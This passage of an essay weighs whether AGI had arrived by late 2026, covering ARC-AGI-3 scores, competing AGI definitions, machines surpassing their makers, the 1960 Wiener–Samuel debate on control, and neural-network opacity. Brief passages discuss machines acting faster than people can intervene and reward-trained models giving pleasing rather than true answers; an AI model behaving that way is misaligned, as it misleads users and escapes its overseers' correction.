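| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. Keeping track of earlier work evidently helped more than extra reasoning about each move.

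TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Many reports also compared that score with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved on the standard setup. On that setup, the new model scored 62.7%. The correction is a good one, but the increase from 7.8% is still very large.

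But the higher figure seems better for comparing Astra with people, because the human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move and continue from written notes. The adapter also uses ordinary features any developer can switch on, as TNW acknowledges.

If the surrounding software counts, someone can hide a solution in it. Researchers built a harness around Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the sample games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so the intelligence was partly the researchers' own. To demonstrate an extreme case, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the sample games by replaying human moves.

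Chollet proposed a sensible rule for such cases after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings, compared with 7.8% without them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes his response. Testers may not use software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. They may use general settings available to every customer, provided they report those settings and the cost. By this rule, the 99.9% counts as Astra's score if "Astra" means the network together with its standard memory software. Brockman takes the same view of memory, and told Stratechery that whether a system remembers by changing its weights or by writing on a scratchpad is a detail.

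The choice of setup can change which model is ahead. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard setup but worse than Sol with OpenAI's settings. By November the leading models were so close to full marks that their order meant little. ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same list has the September model at 99.95% rather than 62.7%, so it evidently uses the more favourable setup where a model has two results.

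With the adapter and maximum effort, the September model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this partly by inventing a compact notation for each game to record the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games, and reported that it had been wrong.

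Astra was less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they completed it, so Astra cost roughly twenty times as much. Solving these puzzles has no practical use, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a machine to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

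### Uneven results elsewhere

Astra's other scores ranged widely. The AGI Society lists results that OpenAI reported, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems almost no one could solve. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers routine business processes.

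None of these percentages compares Astra with people. A score of 41.4% could be better or worse than a typical office worker's, depending on how hard the tasks are and how strictly they are graded. But a firm that gives Astra such work should expect more failures than successes.

The pattern fits an explanation that Gary Marcus offered on the day of the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can give a model millions of mathematics problems and reward every correct solution automatically, but few people could write an equally exact marking scheme for dealing with an unhappy supplier. Marcus also thought the key question was how robust Astra's ability to model unfamiliar situations would be outside the games.

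Outside tests were less favorable to Astra than the launch figures. TNW reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra invented facts much less often than its predecessor but was worse at banking support and at reasoning over long documents. If Astra was an AGI, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1 wasn't one too, or why anyone should date AGI's arrival from Astra's release.

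In two anecdotes from Huxiu, AI performance depended heavily on the job. Asked to build a job-search website for someone changing careers, the previous model worked for 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Employers value knowing when to ask, and task lists tend to miss this skill, though the comparison came from OpenAI. In the other case, an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. Many human shopkeepers also fail, but this result was far from Huang's billion-dollar company.

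### Older tests and a bet

The AGI Society also compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. In Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something that its designers can't explain from its design. The society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for both tests. The Lovelace Test has become much easier to pass since developers stopped writing a system's rules by hand, because they can seldom trace an output back to the design.

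Some other proposals are far more practical. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The robot student test would require a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test would require machines to do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra had no direct results on many of the abilities these proposals would test. The society concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists.

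*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024 on ten tasks. Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

| Who can normally do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| ordinary adults | follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
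| experts | write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| the most able people | write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide the result. Ten separate specialist systems would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, using around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

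A system that did everything in the first two rows would score six points and still lose the bet. To win, it would need two more points from the last row, which almost no human could earn. Winning would therefore be strong evidence of AGI by nearly any definition, but losing would be only weak evidence against it.

The bet's judges have not ruled, but some of its tasks look close to being met. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on the video-game task, although its games are small and wait for the player to move. OpenAI used Astra to put its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into a form that a computer could check, but the bet's clarified rules for that task require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof might well count as a Nobel-standard discovery, but a stronger internal model produced it. The AGI Society makes the same point about Brockman's and Huang's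 claims, arguing that abilities spread across several of a company's systems are not abilities of Astra.

### The case that AGI is here

Agüera y Arcas's view that generality came with language is the easiest basis for saying that AGI had arrived by late 2026. By that standard, AGI arrived years before Astra, and a better model only improves its performance.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reaches the same answer using criteria Forrester had published in August 2025, so it can't be accused of choosing a definition to fit the result. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. Astra wrote small software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3 with a code interpreter, so it builds tools. It also learned the rules of each game, but lost what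 it had learned when the run ended. Forrester finds Astra weak at collaboration.

Forrester's lowest grade requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision. A system that met only this standard would be narrow by most people's standards, and it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy. Forrester's criteria describe a useful assistant better than they define a threshold for general intelligence.

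Astra's use of computers offers Brockman a stronger argument. Earlier models could work only with programs that somebody had specially connected to them. A model that can read a screen and use a keyboard and mouse can at least attempt most of what a remote worker does. Huxiu also cites Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor with early access, who found that Astra could keep working on one complex project for days. He had it build a walk-through model of the ancient Library of Alexandria, a project that combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling. Such work makes people feel they are dealing with a general intelligence, and it supports Brockman's case under the definitions based on paid work. But Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

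### The case that it is not

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He is confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh is relying on a definition of AGI that allows no gaps in ability, much like Legg's minimal AGI. His guess is probably right, but it would be weaker evidence against AGI under a definition that requires only "most" tasks.

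Joscha Bach's objection that language models need far too much training text rests on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Astra needed fewer moves than people on most levels, but this doesn't settle the objection, because a count of moves doesn't measure how much training data the model needed beforehand.

Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did faster what he could have done on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is a weak argument against AGI, since a machine at the human level would do nothing that people couldn't do. It also seems unlikely to hold for the hardest problems in FrontierMath. The second is more serious, but it applies to definitions, such as Hassabis's, that include exceptional achievements, and most people would not meet those definitions.

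OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, but the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover a small sample of those skills. Unlike running a shop, each game has fixed rules, a definite end and no element of chance.

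Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that nobody could judge the claim because AGI has no stable definition. Huxiu goes further, arguing that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, since a real arrival would have ended the argument. But people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Johnson's objection is a fair response to Brockman and Huang, but the claim can still be judged against any written definition.

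### Moving the goalposts

Forrester accuses the sceptics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Marcus helped write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, but after Huang's post he used the ten tasks from the bet as his standard, and some of those require something closer to superintelligence.

Marcus agreed to the ten tasks nearly two years before Astra appeared, so he did not invent them to keep Astra from counting as AGI. But he had two lists to choose from, and he chose one that no ordinary person could pass.

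People have long complained that the standard for machine intelligence changes whenever a machine meets it. Many people treated chess as a mark of intelligence until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and then decided that chess was only calculation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit by saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If people reject every test once a machine passes it, no machine could ever count as intelligent.

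The sceptics' best reply is that some old tests measured less than people had thought. Chess is the clearest case. Skill at chess goes with wider ability in people but did not in Deep Blue, so it was right to revise the test.

Something similar happened to Chollet's earlier puzzles, which are grids of coloured squares stored in computer files as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although its instructions had not mentioned the code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen many such puzzles in training, in which case a high score partly reflects practice.

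A new test is fair when its author can name something that the old test was supposed to reveal and that the successful machine still can't do, but not when the only objection to the old test is that a machine passed it. The foundation does well by this standard because it said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. Its next benchmarks may do less well, since it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Most people would fail those tests, so a machine's failure could not show that it was below the human level.

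Supporters also shift the standard for AGI, but they lower it. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but Brockman's "AGI era" has no criterion that definite.

### A verdict for each definition

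These verdicts apply to the best public models of late 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, used with their standard memory software. They are judgements from incomplete evidence, because nobody has given either model most of the tests.

| Definition | Has AGI arrived? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended range through language | yes, by 2023 | sets a low minimum for performance |
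| Forrester: learning, collaboration and tool-building | yes, barely | the lowest grade needs only one domain, under supervision |
| Morris and colleagues: median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | arguable | strong at mathematics and programming, unreliable in office work; "most" has no fixed meaning |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | only within its games | no comparable evidence for open-ended skills |
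| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult in ten domains | probably not | models still rely on stored notes in place of lasting memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median in all ten faculties | unknown | good tests of several faculties did not exist when the framework appeared |
| Legg: minimal AGI | probably not | Legg himself still treated it as a forecast in November |
| Hassabis: the full range of human abilities | no | Hassabis expects it in two to three years |
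| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | no | too many failures without supervision, and little physical work |
| Forecasting Research Institute: top tenth in every desk occupation | no | one weak occupation is enough to fail |
| Nadella: world growth of 10% a year | no | no large effect on GDP yet |

Lasting memory would change more of these verdicts than any other single improvement. A model that learned a client's habits in March and still applied them in September would close the clearest gap in performance across Hendrycks's ten domains, and it would be much easier to trust with a bookkeeper's job. It would not affect the result of the growth test until firms had reorganised their work around it.

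## What it means for a machine to surpass its makers

A machine can be better than its makers at something without meeting any definition of AGI. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, lost games of draughts to his own program, but nobody thought the program had general intelligence. "Surpassing its makers" can mean at least five things, which are listed in the table. A machine can achieve any of the first four without achieving the next one down.

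| What the machine does | Case | Why the next row doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| beats its own programmer at a task | Samuel's draughts program | the programmer may be a weak player |
| beats every person at one task | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | the skill may be useless for anything else |
| matches or beats individual people at most tasks | disputed for the models of late 2026 | most people can't build AI |
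| does its makers' own job of building AI | parts of the job only | AI is one subject, and a laboratory is smaller than a research field |
| outdoes large organised groups of experts at virtually everything | none yet | – |

### Samuel's draughts program

Like a classic chess program, Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Samuel supplied the features but not the weights. He reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that he did not even specify whether each feature was good or bad for the player.

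Samuel's program found its weights by playing against a copy of itself. One version adjusted its weights after every move, while the other kept the same weights for the whole game. If the adjusting version won, the other copied its weights. If the adjusting version lost, the program changed that version's weights arbitrarily and tried again. Samuel also gave the program a preference for quick wins and slow losses, because without one it would play aimlessly in the middle of a game.

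A small change in how a game-playing machine weights the features of a position can change its move. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, imagines a machine whose weights for control of squares, mobility and number of pieces shift from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. Suppose one move leads to a position that scores 2, 1 and 1 on these features, and another to a position that scores 1, 2 and 3. The old weights give totals of 26 and 29, so the machine plays the second move. The new weights give 25 and 22, so it plays the first.

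After eight to ten hours of play, Samuel's program was better at draughts than he was. This is more interesting than a calculator beating its designer at long multiplication, because Samuel did not know the right weights until the program found them, while the calculator's designer knows every step and is only slower.

Samuel's checkers program had surpassed its maker by about 1960, but this was still a modest achievement. Samuel was no expert, and good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". According to Wiener, it beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but he could beat it again after some more instruction and practice.

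### Beating everyone at one game

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, having lost to him by 4 to 2 the year before. None of the engineers who built it could have come close to beating Kasparov. A machine can surpass its makers at a task, as a crane does at lifting. Chess masters helped the engineers write a formula for scoring positions. Kasparov probably judged any single position better than the formula did, but the machine applied it to about 200 million positions a second.

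Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described this kind of victory decades earlier. He wrote that even a machine that does not exceed human intelligence in any way may outperform people at a task because it is faster and more precise.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, relied less on rules written by people. It learned from records of games between strong players and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to several expert commentators, and the program estimated that a human player would choose it about once in ten thousand times. The move turned out to be excellent, so on this point AlphaGo had gone beyond what anyone, including its makers, knew about Go.

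Neither match could prove that a machine was better than every person. Deep Blue beat one man by one point over six games, and IBM then retired it. Later programs were clearly better than any person in ordinary play, but even they had weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. He slowly surrounded its stones in a pattern that it failed to recognise as dangerous. Another program had found the weakness, but Pelrine played without its help.

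### Most tasks, and the makers' own job

A machine that matched individual people at most tasks would be an AGI by many definitions, but it might still be unable to do its makers' jobs. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The median adult can't design a neural network or tell whether an experiment with one has gone wrong, so a machine at that level might not be able to either. A definition that requires the machine to beat the best people in every desk job would include AI research, because AI research is a desk job.

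Conversely, a system might become an excellent AI researcher while remaining too unreliable to run a shop, because AI research happens mostly on computers and a program can often measure quickly whether a change has helped.

Machines have already done parts of AI research better than their makers. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and keeps the best. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and it found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training them, which cut their training time by about 1%. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and choosing problems is a large part of research. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

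### Outdoing a whole research field

A modern AI system has many makers. A large laboratory employs thousands of people, who together can do far more than any of them could alone, so a machine that outperforms each of them individually may still be far less capable than the organisation.

For this reason, Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against large groups of people. An ASI would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It would have to do so on virtually all tasks, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, this means producing better work within a year than the experts would in 300,000 person-years.

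The 2010 cutoff for technology keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and with no limit on tools they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one themselves. Genewein and colleagues judge that people could not build one in ten years with the technology of 2010.

Nobody can run this comparison directly, because it would mean hiring the experts, taking away everything invented since 2010 and waiting ten years. The group is also idealised, since no real organisation of 30,000 people is well coordinated. A historical example can serve as a rough substitute. In the four decades to the end of 2010, laboratories around the world determined the shapes of about 70,000 proteins. In 2022, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million. A prediction is less certain than a measurement, but it is hard to see how 30,000 biologists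 could have come close to that number by laboratory work.

AlphaFold shows that a machine can outdo a large group of experts at one task, which is why the words "virtually all tasks" matter so much in the criterion. A system that meets the criterion would also meet the other four standards in the table, but none of those four guarantees all the others.

### What chess teams show about the alternative

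Genewein and colleagues offer a second criterion, "human obsolescence". A system would be an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. This avoids having to choose a date, because the people may use whatever tools they like.

Chess is a good test of the idea because people and programs have played it as teams. Kasparov helped to start these events in 1998, the year after his defeat. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Their strength was in running the programs, for example deciding which positions to examine more deeply and what to do when two programs recommended different moves.

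Eight years after Deep Blue's victory, a chess machine could beat anyone alive but still played better with human help, so it did not yet meet the second criterion.

A tester who had tried only grandmasters might have underestimated how much people could contribute, since these two amateurs contributed more. This makes the criterion hard to apply. A team can always leave the machine alone, so the best possible team should do at least as well as the machine. To show that people add nothing, one would have to show that no group, working in any way, could do better, and a few failed attempts can't establish that.

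Programs have since improved so much that a person's help is worth little or nothing in normal play. The best remaining evidence on whether people can still help comes from correspondence chess, in which players may consult programs and think for days about a move. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws. This may mean that people no longer contribute anything, or it may mean that chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case even a useful suggestion would rarely change the result.

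A very simple program can play noughts and crosses without ever losing, and 30,000 experts could not improve its results, yet the program is not remotely superintelligent. The criterion is informative only where there is room to do better. Genewein and colleagues avoid the silliest cases by applying it to general intelligence rather than to one game.

They still prefer the first criterion. The second may be much harder to meet, because people with good AI tools might still add something long after a machine had overtaken any group without such tools. They also worry that readers will take "obsolescence" too literally. Even if people could no longer improve a system's reasoning, someone would have to decide what to use it for. In chess, the rules define the goal, but most work has no such rules.

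### Wiener against Samuel

Samuel's program led to an argument in the journal *Science* in 1960 about whether a machine can go beyond its makers in any sense that should worry them. Wiener, who taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published his article in May. Wiener argued roughly as follows:

1. A learning machine can change its own policy by studying past games, and can come to beat its programmer with tactics that the programmer did not foresee.
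2. Machines act much faster than people.
3. People may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but perhaps not before it has finished its task, "or even within any given number of years or generations".
4. To prevent a disaster, people have to understand what is happening while they can still intervene.

Norbert Wiener concluded that people might be able to control a machine in theory and still fail to stop it before it did harm. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a nervous disorder in which the patient's muscles work but the patient gets no signals about where the limbs are, and so falls over.

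The factory can be dangerous without being cleverer than its designer, if it acts fast and has a badly chosen goal. Much of Wiener's warning would therefore stand even if no machine had ever beaten its programmer. Speed alone is not enough to make a machine dangerous, though. A fuse acts faster than any person could, but electricians do not worry about it because they know in advance exactly what it will do. The claim about learning matters because people lose that knowledge when a machine learns.

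Samuel replied in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves the core of his argument, which also has four parts:

1. A machine has no will and does not work by magic, and apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in".
2. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's. The programmer either stated them in advance or specified the rules for deriving them.
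3. The machine cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic, or else believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* gives a fuller version of Samuel's sentence about what comes out of a machine, in which he contradicts Wiener by name. Samuel's position is a little surprising because his own program, which he reported had learned to play better than he did, was Wiener's best evidence. Samuel agreed with Wiener about the results of the games but not about what they meant.

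Samuel had not changed his mind when he commented on an earlier paper by Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). He called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and almost a paranoid obsession. He also pointed out that Wiener had underestimated computers in 1952, when Wiener thought much information processing would remain beyond them. In a draft, Samuel (1981) complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

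The complaint is partly fair, because the owner of the bottle factory chose the goal. But two decades without a disaster were weak evidence against Wiener's argument about learning, because most computers in use in 1981 followed rules that people had written. Samuel's reply fits those machines well.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answers

Samuel's argument was more than a century old. Ada Lovelace had made it in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Turing quotes her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as writing that the machine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

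People often remember Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine as a claim that a machine can do only what its programmers tell it. Turing noticed that she did not use the word "only". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the Engine on the evidence available to her and had not ruled out machines that learn. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any of them could originate something, the Engine could too.

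If the stronger version of Lovelace's objection means that machines never do anything really new, Turing doubted that people could be sure of doing so themselves, since an "original" idea may have grown from something a teacher once said. If it means that machines never surprise anyone, he replied that they often surprised him. He thought people denied this because they imagined that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Mathematicians know the rules of arithmetic but still have to work out what follows from them.

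Surprise is weaker evidence than it looks that a machine has surpassed its maker. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him because he had calculated carelessly. A badly wired lamp can surprise its owner too. Turing also wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the next one, but as the program's author he could predict it by following the instructions.

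Turing's better answer concerns learning. He wrote that people who use a computer for calculation try to keep a clear picture of what it is doing at every moment. But the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He even allowed for the possibility that engineers might build a working machine by experiment and be unable to properly describe how it operates, which fits the developers of modern neural networks rather well.

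The objection remained popular. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) correctly told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions followed logically from its data and program. He added that people had to tell it in minute detail both what to do and how to do it. Samuel's program had already shown that the second claim was false, because nobody had told it how much a piece was worth compared with mobility.

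### Which premise fails when machines learn

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that everything a machine does results from its program, its data and its inputs. This is also true of learned behaviour. If someone repeated the training of a language model with exactly the same text, random numbers and order of calculation, they would get the same model. The phrase can also mean that the programmer knew about or intended the machine's behaviour, and this stops being true when a machine learns.

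Samuel needed the second meaning to answer Wiener, but his argument about magic supports only the first. A result can have ordinary causes and still surprise the person who started the process, so there is no need to choose between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion.

The premise that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed is clearly false. Samuel told his program how to learn, but not how to play as well as it did. The premise about intentions is partly true. Samuel chose the aim of winning and specified the procedure that produced the weights. But it would be odd to call the program's resulting preference for one kind of position his intention, since he did not choose that preference himself.

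This premise is even weaker for a language model. Its makers reward some outputs and penalise others instead of writing its aims into the program, and quite different aims could earn the same rewards. A model that gives pleasing answers may score as well as one that gives true answers if the people marking the answers can't tell the difference.

Wiener's reply to Samuel's objection is also imperfect, because knowing how a machine will play isn't enough to beat it. In the later book, Wiener grants that the programmer built in the machine's abilities in one sense, but argues that Samuel should have had no trouble beating it if he had foreseen all its new habits. Deep Blue's engineers could have memorized its entire scoring formula and still lost, because none of them could examine 200 million positions a second. The better evidence against Samuel is that he left the program to find the weights.

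### The Lovelace test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned the objection into the Lovelace Test, one of the older tests in the AGI Society's comparison with Astra. They thought it was a better measure of a machine's mind than Turing's imitation game. In outline, a machine passes if it produces something, such as a story, under these conditions:

- The output is not a fluke caused by faulty hardware, and the machine could do the same sort of thing again.
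- The designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it from its design and the information they gave it.

The test depends on whether a machine's makers can explain its output, while all five standards in the table concern how well it performs. Samuel's program beat him but would fail the test, because he could print out the weights and work through any move by hand. A large neural network that wrote a bad poem might pass, since its developers could not explain why it chose one rhyme over another.

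Whether a machine passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation by its designers. DeepMind's engineers could have recorded every calculation behind AlphaGo's 37th move, and if such a record is enough, no digital computer will ever pass. If the designers must give reasons that a person could follow and use to predict similar moves, there is a good case that AlphaGo passed in 2016. The second reading is closer to the purpose of the test, but it makes the result depend on the designers as well as the machine. A machine that had passed could later fail without changing, if its designers found a better way to explain its moves.

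## When the makers cannot explain how the system works

Designers who cannot explain one of a machine's outputs, as in the Lovelace Test, may still know what procedure produced the machine, how it works internally, what it will do next, or how well it will perform overall. Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing any of the others.

| System | How people produced it | How it works inside | Its next output | Its overall performance |
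|---|---|---|---|---|
| noughts-and-crosses program | known | known | known | known: it never loses |
| classic chess program | known | known | known only by running the program | known: it beats any person |
| large language model | known | mostly unknown | easy to guess for easy questions | roughly known, from tests |

For language models, the biggest gap is between knowing the training procedure and knowing the mechanism it produces. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to find out what models learn, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Anyone who downloads an open model can print all its billions of numbers, but knowing that one of them is −0.031 doesn't help explain why the model recommends one restaurant over another. Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that people cannot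 find what a model has learned simply by looking inside, because training spreads it across many numbers.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Programmers who build a strong chess program can be sure that it will beat them and still be unable to say how. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, met the same difficulty in fiction. In the 1960s he proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent man, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. A writer can say that such a character wins an argument, but can't write the winning argument.

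The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this into a general point, which he named after Vinge. An amateur who could always predict a champion's next move could play at least as well as the champion by making the same moves. So a weaker player can't predict everything a stronger one will do, but can still predict who will win.

This differs from the unpredictability of a coin. Suppose a champion reaches ten critical positions in a game, each with two plausible moves, only one of which keeps the win. An amateur who can't tell the moves apart gives each a 50% chance, and those forecasts would be right half the time whether the champion or a coin chose the moves. But the champion finds all ten winning moves, while the coin would do so in about one game in a thousand. The amateur should therefore expect the champion to win, despite being unable to predict the next move.

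A system can be unpredictable even when its makers know how it works. Deep Blue's engineers knew its formula and still could not foresee its moves. Some actions of a more capable system are still easy to predict. Everyone can predict that a champion will recapture a queen, and that a superintelligence asked for seven times eight will answer 56. The amateur can predict that the champion will win only because the champion is trying to. When a system's aims are uncertain, knowing that it is very capable helps much less in predicting what will happen.

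### What opacity is

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in 2004 while discussing computer simulations. He called a simulation opaque when "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, sets out a stricter version. A process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person, by nature, cannot know all its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, everything that matters for understanding and trusting the result).

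Whether a process is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it, and that can change over time. A network that is opaque to everyone in 2026 might no longer be opaque to anyone in 2040 if researchers find a good way to describe it. A network would be opaque in principle if no human could ever understand it.

Whether a system counts as opaque depends on which steps are "relevant". If every multiplication inside a computer is relevant, then even an ordinary weather forecast is opaque to everyone, since no one lives long enough to check them all. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem is opaque in the same way, since its steps, as Moradifam (2026) notes in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, are clear but too numerous to check by hand. In a neural network, even a single step, such as multiplying two of its numbers, also usually has no evident meaning.

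*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their opacity in practice is easy to accept because they contain so many weights and connections. The paper argues that they are also opaque in principle because they form their own models of the patterns in their data. That reason seems insufficient, since people may still be able to understand a pattern that a machine found. Samuel, for example, could follow his draughts program's play even though the program had found its own weights.

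A developer may also not understand how a trained network gets from an input to an output, or how training arrived at that particular network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the first problem prediction opacity and the second learning opacity. Someone could work out every step by which a model adds two numbers and still not know why training produced those steps.

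Even a narrow system can cause trouble when its makers know how well it scores on a test but not how it works. Ratti describes networks that sort medical images into "cancer" and "not cancer" using non-medical information that accidentally got into the images. If the test images contain the same clue, the network will get an excellent score, and the fault will appear only at a hospital whose images lack the clue.

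### How researchers try to recover the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers look for the features a network uses, trace how those features combine, and alter them to check whether their explanation is right.

As text passes through a language model, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. It would be convenient if each number stood for one thing, such as "this text is in French", but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is to train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the list of activations x as a sum of fixed patterns:

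x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each f says how strongly that feature is present and is never below zero. There are usually many more features than activations, so training has to discourage the network from using them all at once. A typical penalty is

squared error of the sum + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where a larger λ forces the sum to use fewer features. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and guess what it represents.

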